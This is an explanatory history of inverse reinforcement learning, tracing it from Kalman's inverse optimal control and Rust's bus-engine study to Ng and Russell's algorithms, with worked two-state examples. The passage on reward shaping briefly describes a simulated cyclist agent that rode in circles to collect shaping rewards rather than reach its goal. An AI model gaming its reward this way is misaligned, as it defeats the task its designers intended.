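# Inverse reinforcement learning: its history since Ng and Russell, and whether it is still a recent field

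## What inverse reinforcement learning asks

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what reward an agent is trying to obtain from the way it behaves. The name also covers the methods for solving this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, works in the other direction, searching for behaviour that collects as much as possible of a reward that a designer has written down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (1998) posed the problem under this name in a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell (2000) defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior" and gave the first algorithms for it.

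The observed agent may be a person, an animal or another machine. Most papers call it the expert, but "demonstrator" is more neutral, since the definition requires the agent to have a goal but not to be skilled.

### The Markov decision process

To ask what an agent is pursuing, a researcher needs a description of the choices open to it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name the Markov decision process as by far the most popular one. It has five parts:

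- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives a number to each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they are.

"Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

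The reward defines the agent's goal. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the example of a maze in which the agent receives −1 for every step. An agent that maximises its total reward will then look for the shortest way out without being told to. The discount factor, γ, sets how far ahead the agent looks. With a low γ, the next few steps matter most, and with γ near 1, distant rewards get almost full weight.

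A policy is a rule for acting. It is written π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and in simple cases it picks one action per state with certainty. Running a policy in an environment produces a trajectory, the record of states and actions in order:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …)

Two things decide how likely a given trajectory is, the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability as a product of both. With the rewards left out, it is

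p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The value function measures how good a policy is from a given starting state. It is the discounted sum of rewards that the policy collects on average:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. Reinforcement learning solves the forward problem, which is to find an optimal policy for a known reward function. If there are few states and the transition probabilities are known, dynamic programming gives the exact answer by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Otherwise the agent usually has to learn by trial and error. Control engineers study the same set-up but, as Murphy notes, they call the environment the "plant" and the agent the "controller", and they minimize costs instead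 of maximizing rewards.

The smallest useful example has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which do what their names suggest. The discount factor is 0.9. An observer watches an agent that always goes to B and stays there, so its trajectory from A is (A, switch, B, stay, B, stay, …). Suppose for now that the reward is 1 for each step that begins in B and 0 for each step that begins in A. Only four policies pick a single action in each state, so their values fit in a small table.

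| Policy | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in A, stay in B (the observed agent) | 9 | 10 |
| Stay in both | 0 | 10 |
| Switch in both | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Stay in A, switch in B | 0 | 1 |

The 10 is the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.9). The 9 is the same sum delayed by one step. Under this reward, the observed agent acts optimally from either state. In A, both actions earn zero immediate reward, so the agent switches only for the later rewards.

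### Copying, inferring and asking

Now take the reward away. The observer sees only the agent, and wants a machine to learn something from it.

The most direct approach is behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator. It treats the recording as a set of worked examples, here "in A, switch" and "in B, stay", and trains a policy to predict the action from the state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), sets out the procedure: collect demonstrations, choose a type of model such as a neural network, choose a loss function that measures how far the model's actions are from the demonstrator's, and adjust the model until the loss is small. This is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of states and actions. It needs no model of the environment and no further trials in it, which is a large part of its appeal. Its drawback is compounding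 error, in which small mistakes carry the learner into situations that the demonstrator never met. In the example, the cloned policy is perfect, but it contains no information about why it is better to be in B.

IRL takes the same recording and asks which rewards would make that behaviour sensible. If A carried a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, an agent in A could collect 10 by staying there, and the observed agent, by switching, would collect 1. An agent that maximises its reward would not do that. So unless it is indifferent between the two states, B must be worth more to it than A. That is the inference, and it stops there: B might be worth 1 or 1,000, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour (the problem of reward ambiguity). In general terms, given the demonstrator's policy π_E, the learner looks for a reward function R such that

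V^{π_E}(s) ≥ V^π(s) for every state s and every other policy π,

with both values computed under R. In practice the observer seldom has the whole policy. Arora and Doshi point out that no one has a list of what a driver would do in every contingency, whereas recordings of real traffic are easy to come by, and their formal definition therefore also allows a finite set of trajectories as the input.

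The recording alone is not enough, though, because it shows what happened when the agent switched out of A but not what would have happened had it stayed. If "stay" in A also led to B, choosing "switch" would be no evidence that the agent prefers B. To infer a preference from a choice, the observer has to know what the alternatives would have led to, so classical IRL takes the transition probabilities as known. It also has to solve the forward problem. Most algorithms, as Gammelli and colleagues describe them, alternate between adjusting the reward function and finding a policy that does well under the current guess, until neither changes much. Each round requires a model of the environment or fresh trials in it, so IRL is usually the more resource-intensive method. Its main output is a reward function, but it also produces the policy found in the last round.

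A third approach, preference learning, uses a person's judgements instead of observed behaviour. The person compares two outcomes and says which is better, and the learner fits a reward function that agrees with the answers. For the two-state agent, it would be enough to ask whether a visit to A or a visit to B is better. The lecture slides of Stanford CS224R, a course on deep reinforcement learning, recommend asking "Which trajectory is better?" rather than "How good is this trajectory?" because people find the comparison easier. The person judging need not be able to perform the task. Jordan Alexander's example, from a discussion of learning from human judgement in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), is that most people can tell whether a simulated figure is running properly, but almost nobody could specify the sequence of controls that makes it run.

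Fitting a reward to such answers requires no model of the environment, but someone must supply outcomes worth comparing, which are often the learner's own attempts. Turning the reward into a policy then means solving the forward problem, with a model or with trials, as in IRL.

Both IRL and preference learning therefore end with a reward function, and both assume that choices reveal what the chooser values, an idea economists call revealed preference. They differ, according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), in that work on eliciting preferences typically concerns a single choice, while IRL deals with long sequences in which each action changes what is possible next. The sequence matters in the two-state example, where an observer who looked only at the reward of the current step would find no reason for the agent to leave A.

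### Why anyone would want the reward

Researchers have given three motives for going to this trouble.

One is practical, since many tasks have goals that people recognise easily but cannot write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example. A driver balances several aims at once, and it is hard to specify exactly how to trade them off. Alexander asks the reader to imagine deciding exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Arora and Doshi write a reward by hand for a single manoeuvre, a car joining a busy motorway. They give the driver already on the road +1 for an action that reduces the difference in speed between the two cars near the junction and −1 for one that increases it. This rule captures one aspect of a safe merge but omits the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and adding those means more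 terms, weights and tuning. IRL instead learns the weights from recordings of people who already merge safely, though the designer usually still has to choose which quantities, such as speed or distance, the reward may depend on.

Another motive is that a reward function may still be useful after a change that makes a policy fail. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the two-state example, suppose someone rewires the controls so that "switch" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" moves it. The cloned policy, "switch in A, stay in B", now leaves the agent stuck in A wherever it starts. A learner that knows only that B is worth more than A can solve the forward problem again with the new transitions and get "stay in A, switch in B", which takes it to B as before.

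Gammelli and colleagues give a less artificial example, in which a robot has to cross a city quickly and has some example routes from an expert. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no guidance at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that has instead learned that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in none of the examples. They add that the demonstrator's best policy may be wrong for a learner with a different body.

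This argument is easy to overstate, because whether a learned policy stays usable depends on how the environment changes. Arora and Doshi write that even slight changes, for instance in how noisy the transitions are, will likely make it unusable. But if every action in the two-state example did the opposite of what it should one time in ten, "switch in A, stay in B" would still be the best policy. The reward also carries over only if the learner got it right and the goal has stayed the same.

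The remaining motive is scientific. People and animals have no written reward function, and Ng and Russell proposed IRL as a way to find out what reward a natural system is optimising, assuming it is optimising one. Here the researcher is after the reward itself, and a cloned policy might predict an animal's next move very well without revealing what the animal wants.

Inverse reinforcement learning can also be used to predict behaviour without imitating it. Joining a motorway, for example, requires predicting whether a car already on it will slow down. Arora and Doshi list work on anticipating pedestrians' behaviour, and on slipping past a perimeter patrol by learning the patrollers' preferences and route.

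The name "inverse reinforcement learning" dates from 1998. In a survey first posted twenty years later, Arora and Doshi still called the field "relatively new".

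## The same question in control theory and economics, 1964 to 1997

Control engineers took up the problem in the early 1960s, long before it was called inverse reinforcement learning and soon after they had learned to compute the best control rule for a given cost function. In a RAND memorandum, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and looked for the criterion that makes it optimal. They found methods for some simple cases. Mathematicians had long known the similar inverse problem of the calculus of variations, which starts from equations of motion and looks for a quantity that is minimised, or at least stationary, along the motions they describe.

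### Kalman's answer for linear systems

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, the engineer Rudolf Kalman (1964) set out to find all the costs for which a given control rule is optimal, and he analyzed the problem fully for one class of systems. Five restrictions made the problem tractable. The system is linear with constant coefficients, the control rule is also linear and constant, the controller can measure every state variable, there is only one control variable, and the cost is quadratic, meaning that it adds up weighted squares and products of the variables.

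The simplest case has a single state variable x, say the deviation of a machine from its set point, which changes according to

dx/dt = ax + u

Here u is the control. If a is positive, the deviation grows when nobody intervenes. The rule u = −kx pushes back in proportion to the deviation, and under it dx/dt = (a − k)x, so the deviation dies away whenever k is greater than a. The cost is the integral over all future time of

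qx² + u²

where q is the importance of deviation relative to effort. Fixing the weight on u² at 1 loses nothing, because doubling both weights leaves the best rule unchanged. (This is reward ambiguity in its mildest form.)

To find the best rule for a given q, suppose that the lowest achievable cost from x is px², for some number p. At every moment the optimal control must balance the cost it incurs now against the change in the cost still to come:

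0 = min over u of [ qx² + u² + 2px(ax + u) ]

The minimum is at u = −px, so k = p, and putting this back into the equation gives q + 2ak − k² = 0. An engineer with the forward problem knows q and solves for k. For the inverse problem, the same equation gives the answer at once:

q = k² − 2ak

A negative q would make deviation desirable, so the rule is optimal only if k² − 2ak is not negative. When a = 1, a gain of k = 3 gives q = 3, an ordinary cost. A gain of k = 1.5 also stabilises the system but gives q = −0.75, so it is not optimal for any admissible cost.

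The reason becomes plain when one adds up what each rule costs, starting from x = 1.

| Gain k | Total squared effort | Total squared deviation | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 3 |

The gentle rule, k = 1.5, takes exactly as much effort as k = 3 and leaves four times the deviation. It pushes less hard, but the deviation lasts longer, so the controller has to keep pushing for longer. Nobody who disliked both effort and deviation would choose it, however they weighted the two. At k = 2 the implied q is zero, and this rule stabilises the system with the least effort.

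For systems with more state variables, Kalman proved that a stable rule is optimal if and only if its "return difference" has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. The return difference measures how much feedback shrinks the effect of variations in the system's components. In the scalar case it equals 1 + k/(iω − a) at frequency ω. For slow variations, where ω is close to zero, its absolute value is about 2 when k = 3, so feedback roughly halves their effect. When k = 1.5 the value is about 0.5, and feedback roughly doubles their effect. Requiring a value of at least one at every frequency gives the earlier condition, k² − 2ak ≥ 0. The theorem connected the new theory of optimal control to the older view of feedback as protection against unreliable parts.

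None of this work involves a demonstrator. Kalman used no data, and the control rule is given as an exact formula rather than a record of what someone did. The inverse problem could also serve as a design method. In *On the Optimal Angular Velocity Control of Asymmetrical Space Vehicles*, Debs and Athans (1968) used it to derive the torques that bring a spacecraft's rotation to rest, not to find out what anybody wanted.

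### The human operator as an optimal controller

In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (1965), R. W. Obermayer and F. A. Muckler replaced Kalman's control rule with a human operator. They were working for the Bunker-Ramo Corporation under a NASA contract. They studied manual tracking, in which an operator watches an error on a display and moves a control to cancel it, much as a pilot does. Two other engineers, McRuer and Krendel, had written in 1957 that such an operator seems to optimise by some internal criterion, which would be hard to specify. Obermayer and Muckler proposed to calculate that criterion.

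They also had a practical complaint. Optimal control theory requires engineers to specify a cost function, and they seldom know which one to choose. Some were trying one after another until the resulting controller looked good, which meant that the real criterion was their own judgement.

Earlier work on human operators had tested a criterion chosen in advance. In 1960, for example, Leonard varied the parameters of published operator models to see whether other values would have produced a smaller mean squared error, and concluded that trained people often come close to the minimum, given their limitations. The exception was aileron control in a simulated chase with an F-80 jet, where the subject controlled the ailerons only loosely and concentrated on pitch. A score for aileron error alone cannot represent that trade-off.

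Inferring the criterion from behaviour avoids having to guess it, but Obermayer and Muckler noticed that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some cost function if the choice of function is unrestricted. They therefore adopted Kalman's restrictions, including the quadratic cost function, and required that the system be stable, that the control be able to move it to any state, and that its output depend on every state variable. They admitted that this excluded many interesting problems.

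Obermayer and Muckler started from transfer functions rather than recordings. These were formulas that other researchers had fitted to the way an operator's response depends on the displayed error. They combined each formula with the dynamics of the machine and rearranged the result into a system to be controlled and a constant control rule. They left out the operator's reaction delay, assuming it was inadvertent and not part of the attempt to track well. This gave them the matrix version of the scalar equation above, with known gains and unknown cost weights. Because it has too few equations to determine every weight, they set the weight on control effort to 1 and the weights on products of different state variables to zero. A pair of FORTRAN programs then computed the remaining weights, one for each state variable.

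In the simplest model, the operator has a gain and a lag, and the answer is q = K(K + 2α), where K is the gain divided by the lag time and α is the rate at which the response decays by itself. This is the scalar formula with a = −α. When K is much larger than α, q is roughly K², so an operator who kept to one criterion would keep K roughly constant. Elkind and Forgie had reported a roughly constant K in 1959 for operators tracking a variety of input signals, which Obermayer and Muckler found encouraging.

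The more elaborate models gave worse results. For pilot models published by Adams in 1963, the calculation produced three weights for each of eight parameter sets. The first weight ranged from about 64 to about 5,300, and the third was negative in all eight cases. Taken literally, a negative weight means the pilot wanted the error in that variable to be larger.

Obermayer and Muckler did not take the negative weights literally. The pilots might have been minimising something that is not quadratic, such as the absolute size of the error. Or the fitted formulas might have been wrong, since the negative weights appeared where the formula made the operator respond to only some of the state variables. In one such case they added a moderate response to a missing variable, and all the weights came out positive. Whether a person's behaviour was judged optimal at all could therefore depend on a term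 that the original measurements may have been too coarse to detect.

There was also very little data, generally one subject per condition, and the report's summary calls it "inconclusive". The experiments were partly to blame. Their instructions implied some vague minimisation of error without saying how much effort or jerkiness was acceptable, so subjects were free to do "various different tasks at their own whimsy".

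Operators adapt when the machine changes, so a formula fitted to their behaviour on one machine fails on another. Obermayer and Muckler thought that the criterion might stay the same while the behaviour changed, in which case one criterion could replace a range of fitted models. Ng and Russell defended the reward function on similar grounds 35 years later.

### Economists estimate the objective

Economists were already familiar with revealed preference, but they needed more advanced tools to study decisions with consequences over many years, and some of these came from control theory. Economists now remember Kalman mainly for a filter, an algorithm that estimates hidden, changing quantities from observations. In *Kalman on dynamics and control*, Bernhard and Deschamps (2017) also credit Kalman with a key part in recursive macroeconomics, which treats economic decisions as control problems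 solved period by period.

Such a model maps preferences, technology and information to behaviour. The econometrician observes the behaviour and tries to infer the other three. In *Mechanics of Forming and Estimating Dynamic Linear Economies*, Hansen, McGrattan and Sargent describe estimation as, roughly speaking, inverting that mapping. This is usually called structural estimation because it aims to recover the decision problem behind the behaviour, not only a statistical summary of the behaviour.

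An early example is the demand for labour. A firm that finds it costly to change its workforce has to look ahead when it hires, so its hiring reflects both its costs and its expectations. Sargent (1978), in *Estimation of Dynamic Labor Demand Schedules Under Rational Expectations*, separated the two by assuming rational expectations, meaning that firms forecast as well as the model would. The data were straight-time employment, overtime employment and the real wage. A purely statistical model would predict each of these from the past values of all three, with every coefficient free. Sargent's theory relates the coefficients to one another, which leaves fewer free parameters and allows the theory to be tested against the data. Obermayer and Muckler's calculation could not be tested this way because it used one equation for each weight it produced. Sargent estimated the parameters by maximum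 likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. He then used the model to re-examine a dispute from Keynes's time about how real wages move over the business cycle.

### When to replace a bus engine

Nine years later, John Rust applied structural estimation to the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin. Zurcher decided when a bus should get a rebuilt engine, weighing the money wasted by replacing an engine too early against the repairs, breakdowns and annoyed passengers caused by replacing it too late. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) tried to infer the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal. In a footnote he called this "the 'inverse' problem" and contrasted it with operations research, which starts from an objective and derives the best replacement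 policy.

Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and maintenance diaries for 162 buses, from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated the model on the 104 buses in the four most recently acquired groups, which gave 8,156 monthly decisions, of which only 60 were replacements.

Mileage at replacement varied from 82,400 to 387,300, so Zurcher was not simply replacing engines at a fixed mileage. In Rust's model, the random part is information that Zurcher has but the records omit, such as a driver's report that a bus is running smoothly, or the lack of a free bay in the workshop. Zurcher takes this information into account each month when he decides whether to replace an engine. Rust objected to adding a random error to a fixed-mileage rule instead, because that assumes a manager who optimises and at the same time departs from the optimum at random.

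The model then works as follows. Let x be the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. The month's payoff from each option is

- keep: −c(x) + ε₀
- replace: −RC − c(0) + ε₁

where c(x) is the monthly running cost at that mileage, including lost goodwill, RC is the cost of a replacement, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the shocks that only Zurcher sees. After a replacement the mileage starts again from zero. Rust assumed that the shocks are independent from month to month and follow an extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail. With that choice the value of each option, apart from this month's shock, satisfies

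v(x, i) = u(x, i) + β × E[ log( exp v(x′, keep) + exp v(x′, replace) ) ]

Here u(x, i) is the month's payoff without the shock, β is the discount factor (γ in reinforcement learning), and the average is over next month's mileage x′. The probability that Zurcher replaces the engine is then

P(replace | x) = exp v(x, replace) / [ exp v(x, keep) + exp v(x, replace) ]

For example, if keeping is worth 3 units more than replacing, he replaces in about 5 per cent of such months. In this model, an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value. Economists call it a logit model, and machine learning researchers call it the Boltzmann model. Rust's likelihood later reappeared in machine learning as maximum entropy IRL.

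Rust estimated how fast mileage accumulates directly from the odometer readings. To find the costs, his program took trial values for RC and for the slope of c(x), solved the equation for v at all 90 mileage steps, and computed the probability of Zurcher's actual decisions under those values. It then adjusted the values and repeated the procedure until the likelihood stopped rising. Rust named this the nested fixed point algorithm because each step of the search includes solving the forward problem completely. On an IBM PC, one solution took about a minute and a full evaluation of the likelihood took about four.

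The table shows the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets, assuming that running cost rises linearly with mileage and the discount factor is 0.9999.

| | Newer buses (bought 1979 to 1983) | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly decisions | 3,864 | 4,292 |
| RC, in the model's units | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
| Slope of running cost, in thousandths of a unit | 4.83 (1.79) | 2.29 (0.64) |
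| Actual cost of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Extra monthly cost per 5,000 miles | $3.75 | $1.70 |

Rust could not infer the units from decisions alone, so he used the actual replacement costs to convert the estimates into dollars. (For the newer buses, the printed estimates multiply out to about $3.91, not $3.75.) Engines for the newer buses cost about a quarter more, yet Zurcher replaced them about 57,600 miles sooner on average. According to the model, he did so because he believed that these buses' running costs rose more than twice as fast.

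To test whether Zurcher looked ahead, Rust compared the model with a myopic one, in which β is zero and only the current month counts. The forward-looking model fitted significantly better on the pooled data and on the newer buses, but on the 1975 buses the improvement narrowly missed significance at the 5 per cent level. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected discrepancies in how the data had been processed and found modestly different estimates but essentially the same test results.

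The test depends on the shape assumed for the running cost. When Rust let the cost take any value at each mileage, the myopic and forward-looking models fitted the decisions exactly equally well. A manager who ignores the future but thinks old engines are very expensive to run makes the same choices as one who plans ahead and thinks they are only slightly expensive. Rust concluded that, in general, nobody can infer the discount factor from behaviour without prior knowledge of the payoffs. He rejected the myopic model partly on common sense, because it implied an implausibly steep rise in monthly costs.

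Rust could also question his demonstrator, Zurcher, which Obermayer and Muckler could not do with theirs. Several cost curves fitted the data about equally well but implied different replacement probabilities for engines with more than 300,000 miles, where there were few observations. Rust showed Zurcher these probabilities, and Zurcher picked those that levelled off at 7 or 8 per cent a month, so Rust kept the straight-line and square-root costs that produced them. This was sensible, but because Zurcher's judgment helped to select the model, his agreement is not independent evidence for it. The model also assumes that the unseen shocks are independent over time, in which case last month's decision should not help to predict this month's. A test found evidence against this assumption for the newer buses, though not for the 1975 ones.

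Rust wanted to use the estimates to answer "what if?" questions. Engine prices had hardly changed over the period, so past data could not show directly how demand would respond to a price change. Once he had estimated the costs, he could change RC, solve the manager's problem again and trace out a demand curve. He was using the reward function as in the two-state example with the rewired controls, except that the new policy was a forecast of what a person would do, not a policy for a machine to carry out. Rust's program had to compute a replacement policy at every step of its search, but Madison did not need a machine to make the decisions, since Zurcher had been in the business for over twenty years. Around 1990, researchers who did want a machine to take over a person's task, steering a vehicle, trained a neural network to copy the driver's actions rather than inferring a reward function.

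## Russell's question and the first algorithms, 1998 to 2000

A network that imitates a driver can steer without an account of the driver's goals. Russell asked for such an account in July 1998, in the short abstract that named inverse reinforcement learning. He wrote it for a conference on computational learning theory, and much of its bibliography is about a different problem, agents that cannot observe the whole state of their environment.

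The inverse problem starts from measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, in a variety of circumstances. The observer may also need measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and can use a model of the environment if one is available. Sensory inputs matter because an agent can respond only to what it perceives. For example, if a bee flies past a flower it cannot see, the observer learns nothing about which flowers it prefers.

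Foraging bees were one of the examples. A bee may weigh the nectar in a flower against flight time and the risk from wind and predators, and a biologist cannot know the weights beforehand. Ng and Russell therefore wanted researchers who study animals or people to treat the reward function as "an unknown to be ascertained through empirical investigation". Russell's 1998 paper also cites two studies of horses, one on gait and energy use and one on a mechanical trigger for the change from trot to gallop. A horse that changes gait to save energy has a different reward function from one that does so to spare its legs, though the two would behave alike at many speeds.

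Russell also cited Sargent's paper on labour demand and a 1994 manuscript by Rust on whether people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the economists' field and IRL have independent origins. That is a fair description of the methods, but when Russell posed the question he evidently knew that economists had worked on it.

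Unlike Rust's model, the first IRL algorithms have no random shocks, according to the Indian Institute of Science lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithms treat every action as the best one available, so each observed choice gives an inequality that the reward must satisfy, whereas in Rust's model each choice has a probability.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal?

Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, which has finitely many states, a reward that depends only on the state, and an observer who knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the demonstrator's entire policy. They characterised all the rewards that make this policy optimal, much as Kalman had looked for all the costs that make a control rule optimal.

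It helps to number the actions separately in each state, so that the demonstrator's choice is always action 1. The condition then needs only these symbols:

- R, the list of unknown rewards, one per state;
- P₁, a table whose row s gives the probability of moving from state s to each state under action 1;
- Pₐ, the same table for some other action a;
- γ, the discount factor;
- I, the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged when it multiplies it.

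The value of following the demonstrator's policy is today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever action 1 leads:

V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

The inverse matrix equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the discounted number of visits the demonstrator makes to s′ after starting in s.

Now suppose the demonstrator departs from the policy for a single step and then returns to it. The reward for the current state is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes, so the departure can pay only if it leads to better states. The policy is optimal if no such departure pays anywhere, that is, if P₁V ≥ PₐV in every row. Checking single steps is enough. Policy iteration, a standard method for the forward problem that Rawat and Rust describe, improves a policy through exactly such one-step changes, and when none is left it has reached the optimum.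 Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

In the two-state example, the observed agent switches in A and stays in B, so action 1 always leads to B and the alternative always leads to A. With γ = 0.9, the rows of (I − γP₁)⁻¹ are (1, 9) for A and (0, 10) for B. An agent that starts in A makes one visit to A and nine discounted visits to B. Its value is R(A) + 9R(B) from A and 10R(B) from B. In both states the condition requires B to be worth at least as much as A:

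10R(B) ≥ R(A) + 9R(B), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A)

This is the inference that the introduction reached informally, now in a form that a computer can apply to any finite problem.

The condition can also rule out explanations. Consider an agent that switches in both states and so shuttles back and forth for ever. In A the condition requires B to be worth at least as much as A, and in B it requires the reverse, so the two rewards must be equal. No preference for one state over the other explains this behaviour. (A liking for switching would explain it, but a reward that depends only on the state cannot express that.)

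### Reward ambiguity

R = 0 always satisfies the condition, because both sides are then zero. Every policy is optimal under this reward, including the demonstrator's. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) that the same is true of any reward that is equal in all states. Requiring the demonstrator's policy to be strictly better than the alternatives would exclude these rewards, but it would hardly help. Skanda Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the 2000 paper, that rewards arbitrarily close to zero would still pass.

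*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates constant rewards from two other sources of ambiguity. Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the behaviour, and the behaviour may not contain enough information to tell two quite different rewards apart.

Changing the reward's scale is harmless, as is adding a constant in the two-state example. Doing both is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. With two states, nothing else is uncertain, because every reward with R(B) > R(A) is a rescaled and shifted version of "0 in A, 1 in B". A third state, C, adds more uncertainty if the agent could move from B to C and back but never does. Its behavior shows that C is worth no more than B, but C could be slightly worse than B or disastrous. The recording also doesn't show whether C is better or worse than A, so it wouldn't help a machine that later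 had to choose between them.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell's 1998 abstract with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. More data of the same kind would therefore not help. Later theorems address which extra assumptions would make it possible to determine the reward. One result, cited in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), requires that the person be fully rational and that the learner be able to design a sequence of tasks for them.

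### Different rewards, same best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already described a large family of rewards that share a best policy. They were working on the forward problem, where designers often add small extra rewards to guide a learning agent. This practice is called reward shaping, and sometimes the agent learns to collect the extras instead of doing the task. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on the paper also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an example from Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

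The remedy is to give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay the agent for changes in potential. A move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Riding away from the goal now costs what riding towards it earned. To see why no policy gains on another, add up the extras along a trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential except the one at the start appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's value from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change. Multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant is also safe. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that any other change can make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the environment.

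In the two-state example, the original reward is 1 for each step that begins in B, Φ(A) is 9, and Φ(B) is 10.

| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Switch from B to A | 1 | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 | −0.9 |

The new reward is very different from the old one, since being in B no longer earns anything. But the observed policy is still the best, because it now earns 0 from either state and any departure from it brings a reward of −0.9. Its values in A and B were 9 and 10 under the old reward, and they have fallen by exactly Φ(A) and Φ(B).

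These potentials are the values of the best policy. As Klassen notes, this choice makes the best achievable value zero everywhere and makes learning easy. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because its immediate reward already includes the consequences of each action. This helps a designer but makes an observer's task harder, because an agent that plans ahead under the original reward behaves identically to one that considers only immediate reward under the new one. Rust had met the same difficulty when he tried to show that Zurcher was looking ahead.

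The example also shows that a reward function does not always transfer to new circumstances. Suppose a learner has recorded the new rewards by state and action. In A, "stay" has a reward of −0.9 and "switch" has a reward of 0; in B, these are reversed. If someone rewires the controls so that "switch" keeps the agent where it is, the best policy is still to choose "switch" in A, so the agent stays there forever, as it would with the cloned policy. If the learner had instead assigned the rewards to moves between states, such as from A to B, the agent would have found its way to B. Both versions fit the original behaviour perfectly. A year later, Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, which excludes most rewards like the state-action version but assumes that the demonstrator's real reward has that form.

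### Choosing one reward

To choose among the remaining rewards, Ng and Russell added what they called natural heuristics. One is to prefer a reward under which the demonstrator's choices are clearly the best. In each state, the margin is the gap between the value of the demonstrator's action and the value of the next best one, and the algorithm maximises the sum of these gaps. Since doubling all the rewards doubles the gaps, the sum has no maximum unless the designer also sets a limit, R_max, on the size of any reward. The other heuristic is a preference for simple rewards, which the algorithm enforces by subtracting a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. Written out, it looks for the R that maximises

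Σ over s of min over a ≠ 1 of [P₁(s) − Pₐ(s)](I − γP₁)⁻¹R − λ Σ over s of |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max, where P₁(s) is the row of P₁ for state s. (The gap in value is γ times the gap in this formula, which makes no difference to which R comes out best for a suitably adjusted λ.) After some standard rewriting this is a linear program, the maximisation of a linear expression under linear inequalities, which computers solve efficiently. Unlike Rust's nested procedure, it does not solve the forward problem again for each guess at the reward.

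For the two-state agent the margin is R(B) − R(A) in each state. With R_max = 1 the program maximises

2[R(B) − R(A)] − λ[|R(A)| + |R(B)|]

Raising R(B) from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the objective and subtracts a penalty of λ, and so does lowering R(A) from 0 to −1. If λ is below 2, both changes raise the objective, and the program returns −1 for A and 1 for B. If λ is above 2, both changes lower it, and the program returns 0 for A and B. If λ is exactly 2, these two answers and many others score equally.

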